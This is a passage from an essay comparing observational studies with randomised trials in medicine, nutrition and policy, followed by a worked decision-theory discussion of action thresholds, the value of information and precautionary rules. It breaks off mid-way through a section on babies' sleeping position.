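James Heckman and Joseph Hotz argued in 1989 that economists could have rejected the worst estimates without a trial, by testing the assumptions behind them. For example, if the adjustments have made two groups comparable, their adjusted earnings should have been similar before the programme began. But such a test can also reject an estimate that happens to be right. One of LaLonde's estimates for women was only $19 from the trial's figure, although the groups' adjusted earnings before training had differed by $1,550.

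*Which Comparison-Group*, a guide for people evaluating social programmes, recommends choosing comparison groups that are very similar, including on earlier measurements of the outcome. It warns that statistical adjustment probably won't make up for large initial differences. Even before any trial exists, a reader can check whether a study's groups started out similar and, if they did, give its result a higher starting probability of being right.

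### The comparisons in medicine

Medicine has a much larger record, because researchers have often studied the same treatment both with and without random assignment. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) pooled 34 earlier reviews, covering 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies, in the Cochrane review *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*. For each earlier review, they divided the relative risk in the trials by the relative risk in the observational studies, so a result of 1 would mean the two agreed. The average was 1.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.15. At that average, if observational studies found that a treatment reduced a risk by 25 per cent, trials would find a reduction of 19 per cent.

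Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, examined 346 questions about drugs for which earlier reviewers had combined randomised trials with non-randomised studies. On average, the results of the two kinds of study did not clearly differ.

Other researchers have used target trial emulation to copy particular trials and compare the results. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed 106 emulations from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE.

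| Comparison | Overall agreement | Individual disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Toews and colleagues | Trials' ratios 8% higher on average | 10 of 28 pairs probably pointed in opposite directions |
| Salcher-Konrad and colleagues | No clear average difference | 35% differed at least twofold, 16% by more than chance would explain |
| RCT-DUPLICATE | Correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of results | About a quarter disagreed |
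| Wang and colleagues | Correlation of 0.58, no clear average difference | 21% differed by more than chance would explain |

The averages understate the disagreement between observational studies and trials, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If half of all observational studies doubled the true effect and the other half halved it, the average error on a ratio scale would be zero even though every study was wrong. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found this kind of pattern in 29 reviews. The typical observational result was only 8 per cent below the trial result, but 43 per cent of the differences were "extreme", and in 18 per cent of comparisons the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

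Salcher-Konrad and colleagues estimated how much the discrepancies between observational studies and trials vary from one drug question to another, after allowing for chance. Suppose observational studies of a new drug find an odds ratio of 0.7. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimated spread implies that a very large set of trials could find anything from 0.44 to 1.23, or from a big benefit to a moderate harm. The spread was less than half as wide for studies that counted deaths. For those, an odds ratio of 0.7 would correspond to between 0.56 and 0.87 if there is no average error. People seldom disagree about whether a patient has died, but knowing what a patient is taking may change how a doctor judges pain or recovery.

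Comparing studies by their statistical conclusions exaggerates the disagreement. Trials and other studies reached different conclusions on 38 per cent of the drug questions, usually because one found a significant benefit and the other was inconclusive. But two identical trials, each with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, would differ in this way 32 per cent of the time. Many of the drug trials were small, with a median of 100 participants. Trials and other studies found significant effects in opposite directions on only 4 of the 346 questions.

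One part of the Cochrane review does match Gwern's coin flip. Of the ten observational estimates that were statistically significant, the trials confirmed five with a significant result. But ten is a small number, and the other five sets of trials may have been too small to detect a real effect.

### Knowing the trial's answer in advance

A researcher who already knows a trial's result may keep adjusting an analysis until it agrees. Wang and colleagues report that all the emulations in their review were conducted after the trial results were published, and that only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Emulations that failed to match their trials may also have gone unpublished. The correlation of 0.58 could therefore overstate how well an observational analysis would agree with a trial when no trial has been done.

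Studies done before the trial are a better guide, but comparisons of them with later trials have had conflicting results. In 2016, Hemkens and colleagues examined 16 questions about mortality that researchers had studied using routine health records before anyone ran a trial. The earlier studies made treatments look considerably better than the trials did, with a ratio of 1.31, and in 5 of the 16 cases the effect was in the opposite direction. But Salcher-Konrad and colleagues found no clear average error across 146 questions on which the study without random assignment came first. The two kinds of study differed by more than chance on 21 per cent of those questions, compared with 16 per cent of all the questions in their comparison.

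A few researchers have published forecasts of trial results before they were known. Elisabetta Patorno and colleagues used insurance claims to predict the result of CAROLINA, a trial comparing the heart risks of two diabetes drugs. They estimated a hazard ratio of 0.91, and the trial found 0.98. Both confidence intervals were consistent with no difference. The forecast was a success, though predicting that two established drugs will perform alike is easier than predicting the size of a large effect.

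### Why some studies agree better than others

Observational results agree much more closely with trial results when the study closely resembles the trial. In RCT-DUPLICATE, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82 overall but 0.93 among the 16 trials the team could imitate most closely. In the review by Wang and colleagues, it was 0.58 overall but 0.83 among the 62 closest emulations. The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose its 16 trials after seeing the results, which makes its higher figure less reliable, but the later review applied similar criteria to many new cases.

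Some disagreements are therefore not evidence of a hidden common cause. Two emulations used records of American veterans, 98.8 per cent of whom were men, to imitate a trial in which 66 per cent were, and a treatment may work differently in the two groups. Emulations also agreed less well with trials when patients started treatment in hospital, because insurance claims often don't record drugs given there, or when the drug took a long time to work and patients outside the trial stopped taking it early.

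The reason people received the treatment probably matters even more. Doctors often have no strong reason to prefer one of two similar drugs, so the patients on each are much alike. People who take vitamins, join a gym or click on an advertisement chose to do so, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that nobody recorded.

Advertising shows how hard this is to correct. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer compared observational estimates with 663 large experiments at Facebook. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, far more than most medical researchers have about a patient. In the median experiment, an advertisement raised the rate of outcomes close to a purchase by 5 per cent. The better of their two observational methods put the increase at 24 per cent. Facebook chooses whom to show an advertisement partly by predicting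 who will respond, so the people who see it were already more likely to buy.

Studies of workplace health schemes have the same problem. Damon Jones and colleagues randomly chose 3,300 employees of an American university to be offered a scheme and 1,534 not to be. Comparing employees who took part with those who declined the offer suggested that the scheme reduced medical spending by $88 a month per person, in line with earlier observational studies. Comparing the randomly assigned groups showed no significant reduction, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded a saving of $88. Employees who took part had already been spending less on medical care than those who declined before the scheme began.

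Elizabeth Wilde and Robinson Hollister tested observational estimates against a Tennessee experiment that had randomly assigned children to small or ordinary classes. They made the observational estimates by comparing children in the small classes at 11 schools with similar children from other schools. They estimated that relying on these comparisons would have led to the wrong decision about reducing class sizes in 30 to 45 per cent of cases. This error rate is more useful to a decision-maker than a correlation coefficient, although 11 schools are too few to estimate it reliably.

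### Food and vitamins

Observational studies in nutrition have a particularly bad reputation. In 2011 Stanley Young and Alan Karr compiled an informal list of 52 claims from observational studies that 12 later trials had tested. The trials confirmed none of them, and five of the results were significant in the opposite direction. Most of these trials tested vitamins or similar supplements.

One of the supplements was beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In a pooled analysis of several observational studies, people who consumed more of it or had more in their blood had 31 per cent fewer deaths from heart disease and stroke. In four trials, people who took it as a pill had 12 per cent more of these deaths than people who did not. People whose diets contain a lot of beta-carotene eat plenty of vegetables and tend to look after themselves in other ways.

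But the trials also tested something different, since they gave people pills rather than vegetables. Lukas Schwingshackl and colleagues (2021) compared trials with observational studies for 97 pairs of a diet and a disease. The trials' relative risks were on average 9 per cent higher, and for a new pair the ratio of the trials' relative risk to the observational studies' could plausibly be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.46. Most of the disagreement came from pairs where the trials tested supplements and the observational studies measured diet or nutrients in the blood. When both had studied the same thing, their results were similar. Someone deciding whether to buy the pills should therefore give observational studies of diet little weight, but the failure of the pills is weaker evidence about whether to eat more vegetables.

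### The reversal on hormone therapy

The most famous disagreement concerns hormone therapy after the menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, which began following American nurses in 1976, women who were taking hormones had about 40 per cent less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. Many other studies found similar results, and a protective effect was plausible because oestrogen improves cholesterol levels. By the 1990s many doctors were prescribing hormones to healthy women partly to protect their hearts.

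The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, tested this by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen with progestin or to a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Women on hormones had 29 per cent more coronary heart disease (confidence interval 2 to 63 per cent), or about 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. In a second trial, oestrogen alone had no clear effect on heart disease in women who had had a hysterectomy.

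*Association is not causation*, a critique of observational research on heart failure, gives hormone therapy as an example of confounding. Evidence for this explanation appeared as early as 1987, when Diana Petitti reported that hormone users in a Californian study had fewer deaths from heart disease, but also fewer from accidents, suicide and homicide. Hormones were very unlikely to have prevented the homicides, so these deaths served as a negative control and suggested that the women who took hormones were already safer or healthier.

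Confounding explained only part of the disagreement. The Nurses' Health Study had compared current hormone users with women who had never used hormones. Many current users had been taking them for years, so the comparison gave little weight to heart attacks soon after starting, when the risk appeared highest in the trial. A woman who had a heart attack in her first year and stopped taking hormones no longer counted as a current user.

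In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, comparing women who started hormones with similar women who did not, and following both groups from that point. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole period. Most of the apparent protection disappeared, although the data were still observational and came from the same nurses.

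The women in the trial were also older, at 63 on average, whereas nurses usually started hormones around the menopause. In the reanalysis, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for women who started within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 for the others. The Women's Health Initiative researchers found a similar pattern when they combined their two trials. The hazard ratio was 0.76 for women within ten years of the menopause and 1.28 for those more than twenty years past it. The confidence interval for the first group ran from 0.50 to 1.16, so the trials did not establish that starting early protects the heart.

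So the case is weaker evidence against observational studies than people often suppose. Those studies had also been right that hormones increase breast cancer and blood clots and reduce hip fractures. But Hernán's team knew what the trial had found, while a doctor in the 1990s would have had to recognise the flaw in the comparison without knowing the result.

In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia that it had introduced after the trial. It kept the warning that oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. The agency argued that the old warnings for younger women were based on results from older ones, and it recommended starting treatment before the age of 60 or within ten years of the menopause. It also said that hormones may reduce cardiovascular disease by as much as 50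 per cent. The trials don't support that figure, which is even larger than the original estimate from the study of nurses. Even if the old warnings were too broad for younger women, it doesn't follow that hormones are a good way to prevent heart attacks.

### Does the record apply where no trial is possible?

All these comparisons come from questions that someone could answer with a trial, and those questions may be unusual. According to *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, the RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules they could measure in insurance claims. Few people studying pollution or childhood poverty have such good records. The exposures they study may also last for decades, and are often correlated with income, neighbourhood and occupation. For such questions, agreement with a trial may be even lower than 0.58.

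The trial record can also understate how often correlations are causal. Nobody runs a trial when the observational evidence is already overwhelming, so the record leaves out successes such as smoking and lung cancer. Suppose researchers find 100 correlations. Twenty are so strong that nobody thinks a trial is needed, and all 20 are causal. Trials of the other 80 confirm 24. The success rate in trials is then 30 per cent, although 44 of the 100 correlations were causal. For a weak correlation, 30 per cent is still the better estimate, because the missing successes were all strong correlations.

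Jan Vandenbroucke has argued that observational studies are more trustworthy for unexpected side effects than for intended benefits. Doctors give a drug to the patients they think it will help, so those patients differ from the ones who don't get it, but doctors can't choose patients according to a side effect they don't know about. The record doesn't clearly support this argument. In a 2006 comparison of trials and observational studies, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that estimates of the increase in relative risk differed more than twofold for 7 of 13 harms. But the relative risks differed by more than chance would explain for only 2 of the 13, because serious harms are often rare and the estimates were imprecise.

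A natural experiment can sometimes take the place of the trial. If earlier correlations between pollution and disease usually disappeared when researchers studied sudden factory closures, that would be a good reason to doubt the next such correlation. This record would be smaller and less certain than the one for drugs, but more relevant to questions about pollution.

### From a starting probability to a new one

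Suppose a regulator suspects that an industrial solvent causes kidney disease, because workers who use it develop the disease more often. The regulator finds 60 correlations between workplace chemicals and disease that researchers later tested with natural experiments. The experiments supported a causal link in 15 of them, so the starting probability that the solvent causes kidney disease is 25 per cent.

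This figure already accounts for the correlation between the solvent and the disease, because all 60 earlier cases also involved a correlation. The correlation is therefore no reason to raise the figure. Only further evidence, such as the results of two tests, should change it.

In the first test, researchers find that the workers don't have more of an unrelated illness that poverty or poor general health would cause. The regulator gives this result an 80 per cent chance if the solvent is the cause and 40 per cent if it isn't. In the second test, researchers find that kidney disease became less common in factories that switched to another solvent. The regulator gives this a 60 per cent chance if the solvent is the cause and 15 per cent if it isn't, since a factory might improve its ventilation at the same time.

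Of 1,000 suspected chemicals like this one, 250 would be real causes. Of those 250, 80 per cent would pass the first test and 60 per cent of those would pass the second, which leaves 120. Of the 750 that are not causes, 40 per cent would pass the first test and 15 per cent of those would pass the second, which leaves 45. So 120 of the 165 chemicals that pass both tests are real causes, and passing both raises the probability that a chemical is a real cause from 25 to 73 per cent.

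A sceptic who has read Gwern might start at 10 per cent, and someone impressed by the drug comparisons might start at 40.

| Starting probability | After the first test | After both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 25% | 40% | 73% |
| 40% | 57% | 84% |

The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent for chemicals that are not real causes. If a single hidden cause could explain both results, the second result should count for less. Suppose a harmless chemical that has passed the first test has a 30 per cent chance of passing the second, instead of 15 per cent. The regulator's probability then rises only to 57 per cent, and the sceptic's to 31 per cent.

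If the workers had instead suffered more of the unrelated illness, the regulator's probability would have fallen from 25 per cent to 10, because that result had a 20 per cent chance of happening if the solvent is the cause and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. Even the person who started at 40 per cent would have ended at 18. People who disagree about the starting probability can therefore still agree on what to do, if the evidence puts them all on the same side of the threshold for acting. Given the actual results, all three should restrict the solvent if the tests are independent and the threshold is 40 per cent.

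## Weighing the cost of acting against the cost of waiting

The 40 per cent threshold for restricting the solvent was an assumption. A regulator can calculate a threshold from the restriction's costs and benefits. Suppose replacing the solvent costs £10 million. If the solvent causes kidney disease, replacing it prevents illness that the regulator values at £100 million, but otherwise replacing it has no benefit.

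Let c be the cost, b the benefit and p the probability that the link is causal. The regulator pays c in either case and gets b with probability p, so the average gain from acting is

p × b − c.

The average gain from acting is positive whenever p is above c/b, so the threshold for acting here is 10/100, or 10 per cent. Suppose the regulator has less evidence than before and gives the solvent a 30 per cent chance of being the cause. Acting then gains 0.3 × 100 − 10, or £20 million on average, although there is a 70 per cent chance that it will achieve nothing.

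The regulator can therefore agree with an objector that the solvent is probably harmless and still be right to replace it. Fisher accepted this kind of reasoning when he said it was rational for a smoker to give up cigarettes as insurance.

### What more evidence would be worth

If the regulator could find out for certain whether the solvent is the cause, it would replace the solvent only if it was, and would gain 0.3 × £90 million, or £27 million, on average. That is £7 million more than it gains by acting without knowing. Boncompte Pons (2018) quotes a 1967 definition of the value of perfect information as "the highest price the decision-maker would be prepared to pay" for it, which here is £7 million.

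The figure is the £10 million cost multiplied by the 70 per cent chance of wasting it. It is highest, at £9 million, at the action threshold and falls to £1 million if the regulator is 90 per cent sure.

Real studies are worth less than perfect information because they can be wrong. In an MIT lecture, de Neufville teaches the value of perfect information as an upper bound and doubts that calculating the exact value of an imperfect study has much practical use. But an imperfect study can be worth far less than the upper bound. Suppose a study has the same chance of giving the right answer whether or not the solvent is the cause.

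| Chance that the study is right | Probability of causation if it finds no effect | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | Nothing |
| 80% | 9.7% | £0.2 million |
| 90% | 4.5% | £3.6 million |
| 100% | 0% | £7 million |

A study that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the regulator would replace the solvent whatever it found. Even at 80 per cent, a negative result only just takes the probability below the threshold for replacing it. Such a study is worth £200,000, though someone who looked only at the upper bound on its value would think it a bargain at £1 million.

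Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, leave the patient alone or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the two thresholds that separate these options in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Suppose the regulator can pay £2 million for the study that is right 90 per cent of the time. The study is worth buying if the probability of causation is between about 4 and 39 per cent. The regulator should leave the solvent alone if the probability is lower, and replace it without further study if the probability is higher.

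### When the objection changes the decision

An objector who lowers the probability of causation changes the decision only if it falls below the threshold of 10 per cent. An argument that cut it from 30 per cent to 15 would still leave an average gain of £5 million from acting. Getting it down to 10 per cent would take evidence nearly four times as likely if the solvent is harmless as if it causes the disease. Saying only that correlation does not imply causation provides no such evidence, and the regulator already allowed for unnamed rival explanations in arriving at 30 per cent.

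An objector can also point to a study that is worth more than it costs, including the benefit lost to delay. Suppose the £100 million benefit would come evenly over ten years, so that each year of waiting loses £10 million if the solvent is the cause. A free and perfect study that took one year would give the regulator an average gain of £24 million, compared with £20 million from acting at once. If the study took two years, the gain would be £21 million. If it took three, the gain would be £18 million, so the regulator should act at once rather than wait for it.

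If nobody can run the study, waiting for it gains nothing. Someone who says "we should wait for a trial" is then recommending that the regulator never act, which gives up £20 million on average. It can still make sense to wait for other evidence, such as the results of a factory closure already under way, but the objector should then say what that evidence is and when it will arrive.

### When the action itself does harm

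So far the regulator has risked only money. Suppose the replacement solvent also causes lung disease, a harm the regulator values at £30 million. The total cost of acting is then £40 million, and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. At a 30 per cent probability, acting would lose £10 million on average.

Pauker and Kassirer had earlier given doctors a more general formula, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive again. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is

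1 ÷ (1 + B/H).

In the original solvent example, B is 90 and H is 10, so the formula again gives 10 per cent. With the lung disease included, B is 60 and H is 40, which gives 40 per cent.

The threshold also depends on how bad the person deciding thinks each outcome is. Suppose a patient has a 15 per cent risk of another blood clot. Observational studies suggest that a drug prevents 80 per cent of clots, which would spare 12 in 100 such patients a clot, but it causes serious bleeding in 2 in 100. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if the chance that it works is above 2/12, or 17 per cent. For a patient who thinks a bleed is three times as bad, the threshold is 6/12, or 50 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, the first patient should take the drug and the second should refuse it, even though both have read the evidence correctly.

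An action can sometimes worsen the outcome it was meant to improve, as beta-carotene pills did. Suppose a supplement costs 10 units and has a 30 per cent chance of producing a benefit worth 100. If it otherwise does nothing, taking it gains 20 units on average. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average gain falls to zero. Evidence that the true effect might be in the opposite direction is therefore a much stronger objection than a mere suspicion that there is no effect.

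### Hill's graded standards

Hill ended the 1965 lecture by saying that how much evidence we need before acting depends on the consequences of being wrong about the cause. On "relatively slight evidence" one might restrict a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do little harm to the patient or the drug industry. Less than four years earlier, manufacturers had withdrawn thalidomide, a sedative that many women had taken for morning sickness and that caused severe birth defects. On fair evidence, an employer might replace an oil that probably causes cancer with one that does not. But Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people use a home fuel they disliked or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed.

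Hill compares these cases mainly by what people lose by acting, but the threshold also depends on what they gain. Susan, the imaginary smoker who would lose 10 units of pleasure by giving up, should have done so at any probability of causation above 4 per cent. Very slight evidence would therefore have been enough for her, although Hill put this decision in the class that needs the strongest evidence.

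This is partly because Hill was writing about making other people stop. Susan knows how much she enjoys smoking, but a government that bans cigarettes imposes one threshold on everyone, including people who would rather take the risk. A warning leaves that choice to the smoker and is less burdensome than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it. Hill's easiest case can also be difficult. If no other drug relieves severe sickness, restricting this one by mistake will cause some women serious suffering.

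Hill thought evidence could be very strong without answering every critic. He pointed out that all scientific work is incomplete and that later knowledge may overturn it, but that this does not give us "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have". He added that most of us still get ready to catch the 8.30 train in the morning, even though the world may end tonight.

### Should the costs affect what we believe?

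Hill also said that, on scientific grounds, a judgement of the evidence should not depend at all on what is at stake. Philosophers had been arguing about this for more than a decade. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid weighing consequences. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

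Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. If the laboratory declared the batch safe or unsafe, its verdict would be wrong for one of them. It should instead give both of them the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide.

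On this view, as in the regulator's calculation, costs affect the threshold for acting but not the probability of causation. This helps explain some disputes over correlations. A manufacturer who says "correlation does not imply causation" may agree that there is a 30 per cent chance the solvent causes kidney disease, but object to paying to replace it. One can find out by asking whether the manufacturer would still object if replacing it were free. If not, the dispute is about cost, and more evidence about causation may not settle it.

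Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 30 per cent is right, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest difficulties for his view. In practice, the difficulty matters mostly when the probability is near the threshold for acting. If the threshold is 10 per cent, the regulator doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 25 per cent or 35.

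A more serious problem is that scientists have to make risky choices long before they report any probability. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Douglas shows in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists run a similar risk when they choose methods and classify data. In her example, a study published in 1978, researchers at Dow Chemical gave rats the industrial pollutant dioxin for two years and examined slides of the females' livers for tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each examination produced different counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree, so they settled the classification by majority vote.

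Counting every doubtful slide as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry, while counting them all as harmless makes it look safer and may lead regulators to protect the public too little. Hiding from pathologists which rats had received dioxin would not fully solve the problem. At the higher doses, where most of the doubtful cases were, dioxin had visibly damaged the liver in other ways, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from treated rats.

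Researchers also had to decide whether there was a safe dose. Each group contained only 50 female rats, so a dose that caused cancer in an extra 1 per cent of them would have added, on average, half a case per group. The study was too small to distinguish such a dose from a safe one. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

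Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they make such choices. But she gives values only this indirect role, and accepts that wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it.

Her proposal risks counting the same caution twice. Suppose a neutral reading of the slides would give dioxin an 8 per cent chance of causing some disease, but a cautious pathologist's reading raises it to 12. A regulator with a threshold of 10 per cent would then act. But that threshold already accounts for how bad it would be to miss a real danger, so acting at 8 per cent loses money on average.

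One remedy is to report the result under both readings and let the regulator see whether the difference matters. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, doubts this can work in general, because a study involves too many such choices to report them all, and heavily qualified advice may be useless to the person who asked for it. According to Brown, most philosophers who specialise in the subject now reject the ideal of a science free of social values. Among the dissenters, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, argue that choosing evidential thresholds by social values runs into the same problem of arbitrariness as choosing them without those values. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that concern for society is itself a reason for individual scientists not to weigh social consequences.

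Brown is right that nobody can report every choice, but a regulator needs to know only about those that could move the probability across the threshold. In the dioxin study, the doubtful slides and the assumption of a safe dose would be among them. Keeping the costs in the threshold as far as possible also makes them easier to challenge, because a manufacturer can dispute a published figure of £10 million more easily than a pathologist's unspoken caution.

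### When nobody can defend a probability

All of this works only if the regulator can estimate a probability. If the starting probability could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent, as it might for a new kind of correlation, a figure of 30 per cent may be little more than a guess. Some decision rules don't use probabilities.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Here it favours leaving the solvent in place, even though it sounds like a cautious rule. If the regulator replaces the solvent and it was harmless, the workers will still get kidney disease from some other cause, and the regulator will have spent £10 million. That is the worst possible result, and leaving the solvent in place avoids it. The rule would lead to the same choice if replacement cost £1 and the possible benefit were £100 billion. Even perfect information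 would be worth nothing under this rule, because it might show that the solvent is harmless, and the regulator would then have paid for it and gained nothing.

Jeffrey calls minimax extremely pessimistic because a person who follows it acts as if nature were trying to do as much harm as possible. He accepts that such caution is sometimes wise, but complains that nobody has explained when.

The economist Charles Manski, whose method showed how little data alone can prove, recommends a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much less an option achieves than the best option would have, given how the world turned out. The decision-maker works out the largest regret each option could lead to and picks the option for which it is smallest. The figures below are in millions of pounds.

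| Option | Gain if the solvent is the cause | Gain if it is harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it everywhere | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Replace it in nine factories out of ten | 81 | −9 | 9 |

If the regulator has to treat all factories alike, replacing the solvent is the better choice under the rule, because needlessly spending £10 million is a smaller regret than missing a gain of £90 million. If the regulator can treat them differently, replacing it in 90 per cent of them is better still. Manski compares this to spreading an investment over several assets because nobody knows which will do best.

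With only two options, however, the rule implicitly assumes that the link has an even chance of being causal. Acting has the smaller regret whenever c is less than b − c, or c/b is below 50 per cent, and someone who thought the chance was even would act under the same condition. If Gwern is right that the chance of a causal link between two randomly chosen variables is about 1 per cent, following the rule would lead to a great many useless actions. Manski would first use any credible assumptions to exclude some possibilities, but a far-fetched possibility that nobody can exclude counts as much as any other.

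Adding an option that the regulator ends up rejecting can also change the choice. Suppose childhood poverty is the only rival explanation, and that £10 million spent on poverty would bring the same £100 million benefit if poverty is the cause. The regulator can afford only one programme and can't split the money. Choosing the wrong programme would lead to a regret of £100 million, whichever cause is real. Doing nothing would lead to a regret of £90 million in either case, so under the rule the regulator should now do nothing. But one of the two programmes is certain to work, and choosing between them by coin toss would gain £40 million on average.

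Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental damage. Under this principle, objecting only that correlation does not imply causation does not justify delaying such measures. But the declaration does not say how probable the damage has to be, and judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires comparing costs with benefits.

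A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this can forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, if an old solvent may cause kidney disease and its replacement, which nobody has studied for long, may damage nerves, the regulator must not allow either. But banning both could close factories, and unemployment also harms people's health, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They may fear the pesticide DDT, for instance, but forget the malaria it prevents.

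This is a decisive objection to the strong version as a general rule, although the philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower one. Borrowing from John Rawls, he argued in 2006 that guarding against the worst case makes sense when there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about what they might gain beyond a secure minimum, and the other options could lead to a result they could not accept. These conditions partly supply the explanation that Jeffrey found missing. They would apply to a plausible threat of catastrophe that a modest expense could remove, but not to the solvent, because regulators routinely trade losses like £10 million and a possible increase in kidney disease against each other.

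### Acting in stages

A regulator can often test whether the solvent causes disease by replacing it for some workers before others. Hill thought that a fall in disease after such action might be the strongest evidence for a causal claim. People who say that no experiment is possible often mean that nobody may deliberately expose workers to a suspected poison, but this does not rule out removing the exposure in stages.

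Suppose the regulator replaces the solvent in one factory in five, chosen at random, and one year is enough to show whether kidney disease falls. If the solvent is the cause, the other factories switch a year late, and the total gain is £82 million. If the solvent is harmless, the regulator loses £2 million. The average gain is 0.3 × 82 − 0.7 × 2, or £23.2 million, compared with £20 million from replacing the solvent everywhere at once. If the answer takes three years, the average gain falls to £18.4 million, and replacing it everywhere at once is better. Many diseases take longer than that to develop, so the regulator would need an early indicator, such as a blood test of kidney function.

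If suppliers can convert only a fifth of the factories each year, some workers will remain exposed for a while anyway, and a lottery is as fair a way as any to decide which factories go first. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to leave workers exposed for the sake of a comparison. Manski makes a similar point about dividing people between two policies to limit regret. If people are assigned at random, the division is also a randomised trial, and the regulator can adjust the shares as results come in.

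An action that can be undone needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose the regulator pays £1 million a year for the new solvent instead of £10 million at the start, and can switch back after a year if kidney disease has not fallen. A mistake then costs £1 million, and the threshold drops from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But this works only if the regulator can recognise the mistake. If every factory switches at once, the regulator has nothing to compare them with, and a fall in disease might be due to better ventilation. A decision that is reversible in principle may also be hard to reverse in practice, as with the American warnings on hormone therapy, which remained for more than twenty years.

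In *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, Gwern takes a much stricter view, calling it unethical to base important decisions on evidence as weak as correlations. Gwern argues that we should ask whether it could be ethical not to run a randomised experiment, rather than whether it would be ethical to run one. Gwern also points out that most attempts to change behaviour, or to improve education or the economy, fail in randomised experiments, with average effects close to zero. A regulator who accepts this should lower b as well as p, since even a policy that works will probably achieve less than the correlation suggests.

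This is a strong argument for a lottery among factories, and for any other trial that someone could run but hasn't. It is much weaker when no trial is possible, because a decision to do nothing rests on the same poor evidence as a decision to act. A decision's importance alone doesn't make it wrong to act on a correlation either. If the solvent were used worldwide, and the costs and benefits were both a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be 10 per cent. But perfect information would be worth £7 billion instead of £7 million, so a study that would be a waste of money for one country's factories could be well worth its price.

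## Three decisions taken without a decisive trial

The solvent regulator knew how bad each mistake would be only because the figures were invented. In real decisions people have to estimate that too, and they easily forget that current practice may also rest on an untested causal claim.

### Laying babies to sleep on their fronts

Cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome, is the unexpected death of a baby for which investigators find no cause. In 1944 Abramson, a New York pathologist, noticed that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although babies didn't usually sleep that way at the time. A short campaign against front sleeping followed. The next year Woolley, a paediatrician, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. The experiment was evidence against suffocation,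 but front sleeping might have been killing babies in some other way.

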